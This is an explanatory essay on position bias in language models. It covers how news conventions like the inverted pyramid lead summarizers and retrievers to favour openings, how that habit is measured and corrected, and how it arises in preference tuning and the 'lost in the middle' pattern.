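# Positional shortcuts in language models, from training text to preference tuning

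## What are positional regularities, and when is relying on one a shortcut?

Positional regularities are patterns in where writers put certain kinds of information. A news report usually opens with its main fact, a scientific paper with an abstract, and an encyclopedia article with a definition. A language model trained on such text can learn these patterns along with the content, and so treat a sentence as important because of its position. The people who judge models' answers also have reading habits, and developers use their judgements to train models.

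Take an invented news item from a town called Tarnford:

> Tarnford council voted on Tuesday to close the town's only public swimming pool. About sixty residents came to the town hall for this week's council meeting. The treasurer began with the pool's heating bill, which has doubled in three years. Two swimming teachers described the lessons they give to local schools. A retired engineer offered to price a cheaper boiler. One councillor asked whether a neighbouring town might share the cost. The debate lasted two hours. The mayor thanked the speakers for their patience. The council meets again next month.

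Now the same item with its first sentence in eighth place:

> About sixty residents came to the town hall for this week's council meeting. The treasurer began with the pool's heating bill, which has doubled in three years. Two swimming teachers described the lessons they give to local schools. A retired engineer offered to price a cheaper boiler. One councillor asked whether a neighbouring town might share the cost. The debate lasted two hours. The mayor thanked the speakers for their patience. Tarnford council voted on Tuesday to close the town's only public swimming pool. The council meets again next month.

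Both versions contain the same nine sentences, and the news in both is that the pool is closing. Suppose a model summarizes each version in one sentence. For the first, it writes that Tarnford will close its pool, and for the second, that residents discussed a heating bill. The change must come from the order of the sentences, since nothing else differs. Position bias is a change in behaviour caused by position when the content stays the same. When it favours the opening of a source document, it is called lead bias. A relocation test moves the same content to another position to see whether the output or a score changes.

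Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put a number on this. Their inputs consist of a question and several segments (documents, or the options of a multiple-choice question), and one segment holds the answer. They place that segment in one position after another, measure the model's accuracy each time, and take the gap between the best position and the worst:

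$$\Delta = \max_{\pi} e_{\pi} - \min_{\pi} e_{\pi}$$

Here π is an ordering of the segments and e is the share of questions the model answers correctly under it. A model that scores 80 percent when the answer comes first and 65 percent when it is in the worst position has a gap of 15 points. The measure averages over a whole dataset, so it can be small even for a model that favours early material on half the questions and late material on the other half.

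Relocation also needs care because order can carry meaning. If "She refused" comes before the sentence that introduces her, the reader can't tell who "she" is. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) raises this concern about earlier work in which researchers shuffled whole articles. The shuffling destroyed coherence as well as position, and either loss could have hurt the summaries. The Tarnford item avoids this problem because each of its sentences makes sense alone.

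### Where texts put what matters

The first Tarnford version follows what journalists call the inverted pyramid, which presents information in descending order of importance. Roberts (2023) explains in *Inverted pyramid style* that this order lets readers stop early and lets editors cut a story from the bottom. Roberts adds that some news stories do not strictly follow it, though the opening of a hard news story always does.

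The inverted pyramid is younger than the newspaper. Until late in the nineteenth century, according to Chip Scanlan's account for Poynter (2003), reporters mostly told events from beginning to end. William Howard Russell opened his 1854 dispatch from the Battle of Balaklava with reflections on valour, and reported only at the end that a mix-up in orders had sent a 650-man cavalry brigade straight into enemy guns and that more than 100 men died within minutes. The dispatch took nearly three weeks to reach its readers by boat and train, so Russell had no need to come to the point quickly. Reporters who used the telegraph did, because it at one time cost a penny a character, and the new wire services wanted short reports that papers of any political colour could print. Researchers who read American Civil War newspapers found many reports in plain chronological order, which casts doubt on the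 popular story that correspondents in that war sent the main news first in case someone cut the wires. The historian David Mindich traces the inverted pyramid to the coverage of Lincoln's death in 1865, but others dispute that too. Putting the main news first is a convention of one trade and period, so there will be many exceptions to it in a model's training text if that text includes older newspapers or other kinds of writing.

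Other kinds of writing have their own conventions. Research papers open with an abstract that summarizes them. Wikipedia's *Introduction to the Manual of Style* tells editors to open an article with a concise definition and a summary of the key points. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) built a dataset from Wikipedia that gives some idea of the effect. They cut each article into thirds, had a language model write a question for each third, and kept a question only if three scoring models agreed that its third answered it clearly better than the other two. About 70 percent of the 481,236 questions they kept came from the opening third. The scoring models saw each third separately, so they could not simply have favoured the top of the page, but the model that wrote the questions may have found openings easier to ask about. Essays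 and arguments often put their conclusion at the end instead.

How well these habits predict importance varies widely, even within news. In *Earlier Isn't Always Better*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2019) compared nine collections that pair documents with human-written summaries. For each document, they identified the source sentences that would make the best possible extract, then measured how many of them a rule that ignores content would select. In Newsroom, a collection of news articles, copying the opening sentences captured 37.8 percent of them, against 9.0 percent for random sentences and 4.4 percent for the closing sentences. In XSum, which is also news but pairs each article with a one-sentence summary meant to draw on several parts of it, the opening sentences captured 8.7 percent and random sentences 8.4 percent. Early sentences had no special value in medical papers or meeting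 minutes either, and in film scripts the last sentences seemed to matter more.

How well the opening summarizes the news varies as much between single articles as between collections. A standard baseline in news summarization, lead-3, copies the first three sentences of an article. Grenander and colleagues compare a cricket report, where lead-3 gives nearly all of the human summary, with an article that opens "Standing up for what you believe. What does it cost you?" and only later reports the news, that a pizzeria shut down after an online threat. They estimate that 20 to 30 percent or more of summary-worthy sentences lie in the second half of news articles. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor*, found similar variation when they looked for articles whose first three sentences could serve as a summary. They required 65 percent of the content words in those sentences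 to recur in the rest of the article, and this filter removed 83.2 percent of the articles they had collected. The figure suggests that good leads are less dependable than journalism textbooks imply, though shared words are a crude sign of a good summary and the threshold was strict, so many of the removed articles may have had useful leads.

### When a cue becomes a shortcut

Position can still be useful evidence. Suppose that in a news archive, the main fact is in the first sentence of 80 articles out of 100, and in the eighth sentence of 2. Someone who has to choose a sentence without reading should choose the first, and will be right four times in five. Someone who does read can start from the same odds, 40 to 1 for the first sentence over the eighth, and then weigh what the sentences contain. In the second Tarnford version, the first sentence is about sixty people arriving at a town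 hall, and the eighth is about a vote to close the only pool. The wording favours the vote by much more than 40 to 1, so a competent reader picks the eighth sentence even after taking position into account.

A reader makes a mistake by ignoring the wording and keeping the odds at 40 to 1 whatever the sentences contain. It is also a mistake to apply the newspaper odds to the minutes of a meeting, where the opening is less likely to be important. Position is a valid cue only while it predicts importance. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when the cue and the content support different answers.

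This definition stays close to the one that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made standard. The paper's simplest example is positional. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. Both rules fit every training picture, so the training data gave the network no reason to prefer shape. The rules gave different answers only when the shapes were moved.

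Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, draw the line somewhat differently, by defining shortcuts relative to the task. They call a correlation between a feature and the answer spurious, however strong it is, if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. For example, water in the background is a spurious cue when the task is to sort photographs into land birds and water birds, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird is the spurious cue. On this view, a summarizer could be taking a shortcut with every ordinary news article it gets right, depending on what the summary is for. If the summary should report what the editor thought most important, position is very nearly the answer itself. If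 it should report what matters most in the text, position is only a sign of that, and the second Tarnford version should get the same summary as the first.

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Lead bias can come from both. Journalists put the most important information first, and Zhu and colleagues point out that most summarization datasets come from the news. A model trained on these datasets learns a convention of journalism as if it applied to documents in general.

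Steinmann and colleagues offer a few reasons why a model would rely on position when it could use the wording instead. Training rewards correct outputs regardless of how the model reaches them. Simple rules are often easier to learn than complicated ones. A spurious cue can also be less noisy than the relevant one, which seems especially likely with position, since a sentence's importance is often unclear even though its place in the text is always known.

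### Source, response and slot

People use "position bias" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Source position is where the information used in a response appears in the input document. The pool closure has source position one in the first Tarnford version and eight in the second. The best-known finding about source position is "lost in the middle," a pattern in which a model uses the start and end of its input better than the middle.

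Response position is where a statement or error appears in a model's response. Suppose a five-sentence summary of the Tarnford item gets the closure right but wrongly says that the debate lasted five hours. If a rater marks the summary down more heavily when this error is in the first sentence than when it is in the last, response position has affected the score.

Slot position is a response's place among the responses that a rater or judge is comparing. For example, a rater might prefer the left of two summaries, and still prefer the left one after someone swaps them. Machine judges can behave similarly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) documents that reward models, which are trained to score responses, favour some answers because of their place in a list of options.

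A single judgement can involve all three kinds of position, as when a fact from the eighth sentence of an article opens a summary shown on the right of the screen. Slot position is part of the comparison, so whoever runs the comparison can change it without changing the texts. Source position and response position are part of the texts themselves, and remain there when a model later trains on them. Evidence that raters favor the response on the left therefore doesn't establish whether they read as far as the article's eighth sentence.

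### From raw text to preference tuning

Raters become involved late in a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the name and then produces unrelated scraps of web text. A model can learn positional regularities at this stage, since knowing what usually comes next in a news report helps to predict it.

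Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses, still one token at a time. According to Lambert, early recipes used around 10,000 examples, mainly written by people, while Tülu 3, a more recent open recipe, used about a million, mainly synthetic. If the example summaries draw heavily on the openings of articles, the model will learn to do that too.

Next comes the collection of preferences. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeller says which is better. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices:

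$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, labellers are expected to choose each half the time. If one response leads by one point, they are expected to choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 percent. The reward model learns whatever scores best reproduce the labellers' choices, whether or not they had good reasons for them.

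Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, which is the language model regarded as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving away from the base policy, the model as it stood before preference tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

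Here π_ref is the base policy, and a smaller β allows more change from it. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and an unconstrained policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. Lambert notes that the reward usually covers the response as a whole. If a summary scores badly because it missed the eighth sentence, the score doesn't indicate which sentence it missed.

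Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward and any β, mathematicians can write down the best policy exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because the reward determines the best policy, Rafailov and colleagues could work backwards, comparing a policy with the base policy to find the reward it implies. This gives the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses to that prompt. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the labellers' pairs, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The formula still includes the base policy, so both methods start from its habits.

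Preference tuning is no longer the only training done after pretraining. Lambert also lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, and current recipes mix such stages over many rounds. But no simple program can check whether a summary states the main point, so raters' judgement still matters a lot for tasks like that.

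Suppose a rater in a hurry compares two summaries of the second Tarnford article, one about the heating bill and one about the closure. The closure summary is better, but the rater reads only the first three sentences of the article, which mention the heating bill and not the closure. The rater concludes that the closure was made up and chooses the heating bill summary. Training on that choice rewards the model for relying on the opening as the rater did, a habit the model may already have had. A rater who read to the end would choose the closure summary, and training on that choice would discourage the habit.

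## What do summarizers learn from the way news is written?

Researchers first measured the link between document structure and model behaviour in news summarizers, before large chat models existed. Most of these summarizers date from 2017 to 2021, and many were small. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes one that had about 21 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned a single task from 287,000 news articles. Chat models learn from far more varied text, so findings about the older systems may not hold for them. But the source of a habit is much easier to find when a model has learned one task from one kind of article.

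### How summaries become labels

An extractive summarizer copies whole sentences from the article, while an abstractive one writes its own. To train an extractive summarizer, researchers need to know which sentences it should copy, but most collections supply only a human-written summary. CNN/Daily Mail, a collection that many of these researchers used, pairs about 300,000 articles with a few bullet-point highlights each. The highlights rarely repeat a whole sentence of the article, so researchers use ROUGE to find the sentences that come closest, and also to score the finished system.

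ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one, called the reference. Lin's *ROUGE* defines several versions. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman." The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three words and one pair with it, so they get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5. Later papers mostly report a variant called F1, which also lowers the score for extra words, and they multiply the scores by 100.

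Suppose the reference for the Tarnford item is "Tarnford will close its only public swimming pool." The article's first sentence contains six of those eight words, and the sentence about sixty residents contains none. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018) turn such counts into labels in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*. They start with an empty extract and repeatedly add the sentence that raises ROUGE-1 the most, stopping when no sentence raises the score or the extract is long enough. They label the chosen sentences 1 and the others 0. In the Tarnford item, only the first sentence gets a 1, because no other sentence adds a word from the reference.

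The network then gives each sentence a probability of belonging in the summary, and training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \omega(y_i)\,\log p(y_i \mid \text{article})$$

where y is a sentence's label and the weight ω makes up for the rarity of 1s. Position alone can reduce this loss a lot. Take an archive where the first sentence has the label 1 in 80 articles out of 100. Leaving out the weights, a model that gives every sentence a probability of 5 percent has an average loss of 2.41 on first sentences. A model that always gives the first sentence 80 percent has a loss of 0.50. It gets there without using a single word of the article, and only the remaining 0.50 is left to gain from the content.

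Reference summaries are also a noisy guide to what matters in an article. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked annotators to pick the most important sentences in 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Nearly 60 percent of the choices fell in the first third, so important content does tend to come early. But in a related test, five people summarized each article and marked the sentences they had used, and at least three of them agreed on only 0.63 sentences per article, out of about 17. A reference summary therefore reflects one person's choice among many reasonable ones. See and colleagues add that a sensible summary can get a ROUGE score of zero if it shares no words with the reference. They suspect that ROUGE rewards safe strategies, such as taking whatever comes first.

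### Lead-3 against trained systems

See and colleagues' abstractive summarizer took more than three days to train and scored 39.53 on ROUGE-1. Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of an article, scored 40.34.

Later systems beat lead-3 slightly. Grenander and colleagues compared several extractive systems on CNN/Daily Mail. Two of them, RNES and BanditSum, are trained by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward. The last row of the table shows the three sentences that score best against the reference, which no real system can know in advance.

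| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Chosen sentences that are in lead-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 40.06 | 17.53 | 36.18 | 100% |
| NeuSum | 40.15 | 17.80 | 36.63 | 58% |
| RNES | 41.15 | 18.81 | 37.75 | 68% |
| BanditSum | 41.68 | 18.78 | 38.00 | 70% |
| Best possible three sentences | 56.53 | 32.65 | 53.12 | 27% |

BanditSum gains 1.6 ROUGE-1 points over lead-3, out of a possible 16.5. It also takes more than twice as many sentences from the lead as the best possible extract does. The best extract's figure of 27 percent probably understates the value of the lead, since a later sentence can be chosen for sharing just a word or two more with the reference, but the gap is still wide. Using ROUGE as a reward did not prevent a strong preference for the opening, which is unsurprising because the reward depends on the same reference summaries as the labels.

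Developers sometimes built in a preference for early sentences. See and colleagues cut every article to its first 400 tokens, about 20 sentences, partly to save time, and found that this gave higher ROUGE scores than keeping 800. Kryściński and colleagues complain that exploiting the layout of news in this way had become standard practice, although nobody had measured how much of the performance came from it. According to *StructSum* (2020), abstractive systems of the type See and colleagues built also copy mostly from an article's first five sentences.

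### Position or coherence?

Kedzie and colleagues found that, on CNN/Daily Mail, 58 percent of the sentences one of their extractors chose were in the lead (roughly the first 100 words), although many of its training labels were much further down. Two extractors with different designs chose the same sentences 88 percent of the time.

Kedzie and colleagues also blanked out one class of words at a time, in both training and testing. Removing nouns lowered the ROUGE-2 score from 25.4 to 25.3 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 5.5 to 3.8 on transcripts of office meetings. A summarizer that does almost as well without nouns can't depend much on what an article is about, and they think the news models mostly learned to recognize the style of an opening. The models also learned something besides position, since they consistently skipped quotations in the lead, which seldom belong in a summary.

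Kedzie and colleagues then trained an extractor on articles with their sentences in random order, so that it could not learn from position, and tested it on normal articles. Its ROUGE-2 score on CNN/Daily Mail fell from 25.6 to 21.7, below the 24.4 scored by copying the lead. On New York Times articles, it fell from 35.7 to 25.6. Shuffling made no significant difference on personal stories from Reddit, and the score rose slightly on meetings.

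Grenander and colleagues objected that shuffling an article's sentences destroys coherence as well as positional cues, so they also tried reversing the sentences. A reversed article is hard to follow too, but position still predicts importance because the main news is now near the end. If lost coherence were the main problem, reversal should do about as much damage as shuffling. BanditSum's average across the three ROUGE scores was 33.85 when they trained and tested it on normal articles, 33.59 on reversed ones, and 29.70 on shuffled ones. Nearly all of the loss from shuffling therefore came from removing positional cues. The comparison isn't perfect, since reversal keeps neighbouring sentences together and shuffling doesn't, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

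The version trained on reversed articles scored only 21.35 on normal ones, 11 points below lead-3. It had learned to favor text near the end, and it kept doing so on normal articles, where the news comes first.

In another test, Grenander and colleagues put a random sentence from a different article in front of each text. Lead-3 lost 5.0 points, while BanditSum, trained on normal articles, lost only 2.1. This suggests that BanditSum could often detect the out-of-place sentence, so it had some ability to use content, but the training data did little to develop that ability further.

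### Other kinds of text

Jung and colleagues tried three simple selection rules on different kinds of documents. The position rule copies the opening, the importance rule picks the sentences closest in meaning to the other sentences in the document, and the diversity rule picks sentences that differ from one another as much as possible. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which are comparable only within a row because summary length varies between collections.

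| Text | Position (opening) | Importance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 39.1 | 29.7 | 29.5 |
| XSum news | 14.8 | 15.7 | 13.6 |
| Medical papers | 37.8 | 43.1 | 39.0 |
| Meetings | 16.4 | 1.9 | 20.4 |
| Books | 40.8 | 39.3 | 24.3 |
| Film scripts | 10.3 | 13.1 | 12.8 |

Position is clearly the best rule only in the first row. In books it is barely ahead of importance, and in medical papers it comes last. The importance rule fails in meetings because people say "okay" and "mm-hmm" so often that the sentences most like all the others have no content.

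How strongly trained summarizers favored an article's opening depended on the collection they learned from. Jung and colleagues trained neural extractors on each collection separately and scored how closely their summaries matched the article's opening, where 100 means identical. Two of the extractors scored 86 and 68 on CNN/Daily Mail, 25 and 14 on XSum, and 19 and 21 on meetings. Each extractor's design was the same across collections, so the preference can't have come from the design alone.

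### From CNN/Daily Mail to XSum

XSum, a dataset of about 227,000 BBC articles, became the usual contrast to CNN/Daily Mail because its lead bias is so weak. This is partly a result of how Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built it in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* BBC articles often begin with a sentence that sums up the story. Narayan and colleagues removed that sentence from the article and used it as the reference summary, so the summarizer's input lacks the opening where the journalist had put the main news. In one example, the reference reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child when it made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal, and the remaining article begins by naming the beach.

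This makes XSum a good test of what a summarizer does when the lead is missing. In *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021) trained extractors on CNN/Daily Mail and tested them on both collections. Their network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives word or sentence order as a separate input, so they could train one version without positions and another with only positions. The scores are averages of the three ROUGE measures.

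| Input to the extractor | Tested on CNN/Daily Mail | Tested on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Words and positions | 32.27 | 10.32 |
| Positions only | 31.29 | 9.91 |
| Words only | 29.24 | 11.42 |
| Untrained: copy the opening | 31.45 | 9.96 |
| Best possible extract | 47.14 | 21.16 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, a model that received no words came within a point of the full model. On XSum, the ranking reversed, and the model without positions did best. The full model was hardly better there than copying the first sentence. It had learned from CNN/Daily Mail to favor early sentences, and it still chose sentences from the first tenth of XSum articles far too often.

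The differences on XSum look small partly because even the best sentence copied from an article scores low. Narayan and colleagues found that 83 percent of the word pairs in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the article. The model without positions gained 1.1 points on XSum, about a tenth of the full model's score, but lost 3.0 points on CNN/Daily Mail.

### Using the lead as the answer

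Zhu and colleagues used the same regularity to create training data. They removed the first three sentences from news articles and trained models to write them from the rest, so the opening served as the summary and no one had to write one. After strictly filtering out articles with unsuitable leads, they had 21.4 million articles, about 70 times as many as CNN/Daily Mail offers. They further trained two general-purpose language models, BART and T5, on this data and tested the resulting models on six collections without training on those collections' own summaries.

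BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 32.83 to 40.52 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 19.26 to 26.18 on XSum. T5 gained about as much on XSum but fell from 39.68 to 38.47 on CNN/Daily Mail. Human raters also saw an improvement. They rated how well summaries covered the important information in XSum articles on a scale of 1 to 5, and BART's score rose from 3.33 to 4.25. Copying the article's first sentence scored 3.17, and the human-written references scored 4.79.

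This training uses the same regularity that misled the extractors, but the model can't use position as a shortcut, because the main news has been removed from the input. A model that copies the first sentences it receives will usually write the wrong thing, so it has to gather the main point from the rest of the article. Zhu and colleagues checked whether their models copied the opening anyway. On XSum, BART's summaries shared less wording with the article's first sentence after the extra training than before, though this is indirect evidence, since a model can also paraphrase an opening. XSum also asks for a BBC article's missing first sentence, which is almost exactly the task the models had practised, so the gain there is weak evidence that they would do better on documents that aren't structured like news.

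### The cost of weakening the habit

Grenander and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train on shuffled articles for a while and then on normal ones, hoping the model would learn about content before it was exposed to the positional cue. This barely changed BanditSum's results. Its ROUGE-1 score stayed at 41.68, and the share of its sentences that came from the lead rose slightly, from 69.9 to 70.8 percent. Two rounds of training on normal articles were apparently enough to restore its reliance on the lead.

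The second remedy gives the model a target for every sentence in the article. They score each sentence s on its own against the reference G, and turn the scores r into shares:

$$P_R(i) = \frac{r(s_i, G)}{\sum_j r(s_j, G)}$$

An extra loss term penalizes the model when its distribution of scores over the sentences differs from these shares. A useful sentence near the end now earns some credit even if it would not be one of the final three. With this term, BanditSum's average ROUGE score rose by 0.15, and the share of its selected sentences that came from the lead fell to 65.1 percent. A cruder term that only penalized overconfidence lowered that share about as much, but its gain in ROUGE was not significant.

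Xing and colleagues tried to remove position information from the model itself. They added a second network, a predictor, that predicts which tenth of the article a sentence comes from, using only the summarizer's internal representation of the sentence. Training alternates between the two. First the predictor learns to recover the position while the summarizer stays fixed. Then the predictor stays fixed while the summarizer learns to keep choosing good sentences and to make the predictor assign equal probability to all ten positions. With only one predictor, the summarizer encoded the position information in a different form without weakening it, so Xing and colleagues kept adding new predictors.

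This raised the average score on XSum from 10.32 to 10.61 and lowered it on CNN/Daily Mail from 32.27 to 32.18. Xing and colleagues also tested the shuffling remedy on their own network, where it worked better than it had with BanditSum. With shuffling, the network scored 10.47 on XSum, with no loss on CNN/Daily Mail.

Those averages don't show the larger loss on articles that put their important sentences first. Both groups of researchers ranked the CNN/Daily Mail test articles by how far down the best summary sentences were, and looked at the 100 articles at each end. The method of Xing and colleagues lowered the score by 1.6 points on the early articles, from 44.30 to 42.67, and raised it by 0.2 on the late ones. The extra loss term of Grenander and colleagues lowered BanditSum's score by 0.5 points on the early articles and raised it by 0.3 on the late ones. In both studies, the improved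 systems still reached only about half of the best possible score on the late articles, so making a summarizer depend less on position did not make it much better at identifying important sentences.

Lead-3 beat all of these systems on the early articles, including the uncorrected ones. In the study by Xing and colleagues, it scored 49.33 on these articles, while the best possible extract scored 49.51. An ideal summarizer would copy the opening of an early article and read further in the others. Grenander and colleagues suggest training a model to predict when the opening is enough, which neither remedy does.

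## Does position bias come from the training data or the architecture?

A summarizer trained on reversed news articles still picks sentences from the end when given normal articles, so training data can create position bias. The architecture may also contribute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and even an untrained transformer is more sensitive to the start and end of its input than to the middle. If that built-in tendency determines how the trained model behaves, changing the training data won't reduce the bias much.

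### Moving the answers in the training data

The best evidence for the data explanation comes from dense retrievers, search models that turn each document and query into a vector (a long list of numbers) and rank documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Many of these models rank a document lower when the part that answers the query comes late in it. Yu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning data could produce this preference for early answers, and whether other data could produce a different preference.

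Yu and colleagues used the Wikipedia questions described earlier, each written about one third of an article. A language model wrote 2.9 million of these, but only 16 percent passed a filter that required the three scoring models to agree strongly enough. To check the filter, they had a language model look for the answer in each third separately. It found the answer only in the intended third for 90 percent of the passing questions it checked, compared with 51 percent of questions where the scoring models had not all ranked the intended third highest.

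Most of the surviving questions were about the beginnings of articles, so training on all of them would have taught the bias under study. Yu and colleagues instead drew four training sets of equal size: one with questions only about beginnings, one only about middles, one only about ends, and one split equally among all three. The smallest group, questions about the middles of the longest articles, had 8,189 questions, so each set took about that many from each of five ranges of article length, or roughly 41,000 in total.

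They then fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each set, for a total of 32 runs. Four of the models were encoders, which can use the tokens on both sides of a token to represent it. The other four were decoders, which process text from left to right as chat models do. The models had between 110 million and 1.1 billion parameters. They trained the models to place a question's vector closer to its own article's vector than to those of other articles.

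One of the test benchmarks, SQuAD-PosQ, groups questions by how far into a passage the answer starts. The score for each group is 1 if the right passage always comes top of the results, and it falls as the passage slips down the first ten. Yu and colleagues summarize the differences between groups with the Position Sensitivity Index:

$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\text{worst group's score}}{\text{best group's score}}$$

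After training on beginnings, Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder, scored 0.672 when the answer was in the first 100 characters and 0.407 when it came after the first 500. Its index is 1 − 0.407/0.672, or about 0.39. After training on ends, the same model scored 0.415 on the early answers and 0.702 on the late ones. Its preference reversed, but its index was almost the same, at 0.41, because the index measures the size of a bias and not its direction. The index would also be zero for a retriever that was equally bad at every position, so it needs to be read alongside the average score.

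| Position Sensitivity Index on SQuAD-PosQ | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Trained on all three equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (encoder) | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base (encoder) | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base (encoder) | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large (encoder) | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
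| GPT-2-medium (decoder) | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M (decoder) | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE (decoder) | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (decoder) | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

All eight models retrieved best near the position that their training questions had asked about. Balanced training gave each model its lowest index, reducing it by 56 to 87 percent across three benchmarks. That range slightly overstates the benefit, because it compares balanced training with whichever lopsided set did worst for each model. Compared with training on beginnings, which is more common in practice, balanced training still reduced the index on SQuAD-PosQ by at least half for every model. It lost little accuracy, giving five of the eight models their best average score on this benchmark and coming within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

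Questions about openings could differ from questions about endings in more than position, so Yu and colleagues also ran a relocation test. For 15,000 held-out questions, they placed the third of the article containing the answer at the beginning, middle or end. The average score of ModernBERT-base changed by up to 38 points out of 100 after training on beginnings, by up to 32 after training on ends, and by 0.7 after balanced training. Qwen3-0.6B also kept its learned preferences in six other languages, including Arabic and Korean, after fine-tuning only in English, so it can't just have learned the wording of English openings.

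Yu and colleagues explain the results as shortcut learning. If the answer is always at the beginning, any feature tied to the beginning helps match a question with its article, so training strengthens it. A single vector also can't hold everything in a long document, and training only on questions about openings doesn't reward a model for encoding the rest.

Standard benchmarks may not expose the problem. Yu and colleagues also tested the retrievers on three datasets from BEIR, a widely used collection of search tasks. In two of them, FEVER and HotpotQA, the evidence is mostly near the start of the document. Averaged over the eight models, training on beginnings scored higher than balanced training on both FEVER (0.491 to 0.357) and HotpotQA (0.338 to 0.284). On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, balanced training scored higher (0.393 to 0.351). A developer who chose the retriever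 with the best average over the three datasets would pick the one trained on beginnings, and those scores would not show how badly it handles late evidence.

### What training asks a model to recall

Training on one position explains a preference for that position, but in the lost-in-the-middle pattern, models favour both ends of the input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trace this pattern to two kinds of prediction that a model can be trained to make. Some need information from anywhere in the input, and others mostly need what came last.

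The task for each demand comes from research on human memory. In free recall, the model receives a list of 64 random nouns and has to repeat all of them, in any order. In running span, it has to repeat only the last one to seven nouns, with the number drawn at random. The model therefore always needs the final noun, but it needs the seventh from the end only one time in seven if all seven numbers are equally likely.

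Starting from random weights, Salvatore and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. On the running span task, the models best recalled the nouns nearest the end. On free recall, they remembered nearly everything, but tended to begin with the first noun and continue in order. When trained on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models recalled the start and end of the full list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost all of the list, but now sometimes began from the start and sometimes from the end.

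The recency is easy to explain, because running span requires the last nouns most often, so training puts the most pressure on getting those right. Primacy is harder to explain, because free recall requires every noun equally often. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that it also depends on processing the list from left to right, so they tried free recall on two other architectures. A recurrent network, an older type of model that processes a sequence one item at a time, recalled the start of the list best and usually began there. T5 has an encoder that processes the whole list in both directions and a decoder that then writes the answer from left to right. It showed no primacy and was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list.

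Since T5 also writes from left to right, the comparison suggests that primacy comes from how a model reads the list, and that demand spread evenly across the list isn't enough to produce it. But the comparison covers only two models, and T5 differs from the recurrent network in much more than the direction of reading, so I wouldn't put too much weight on it.

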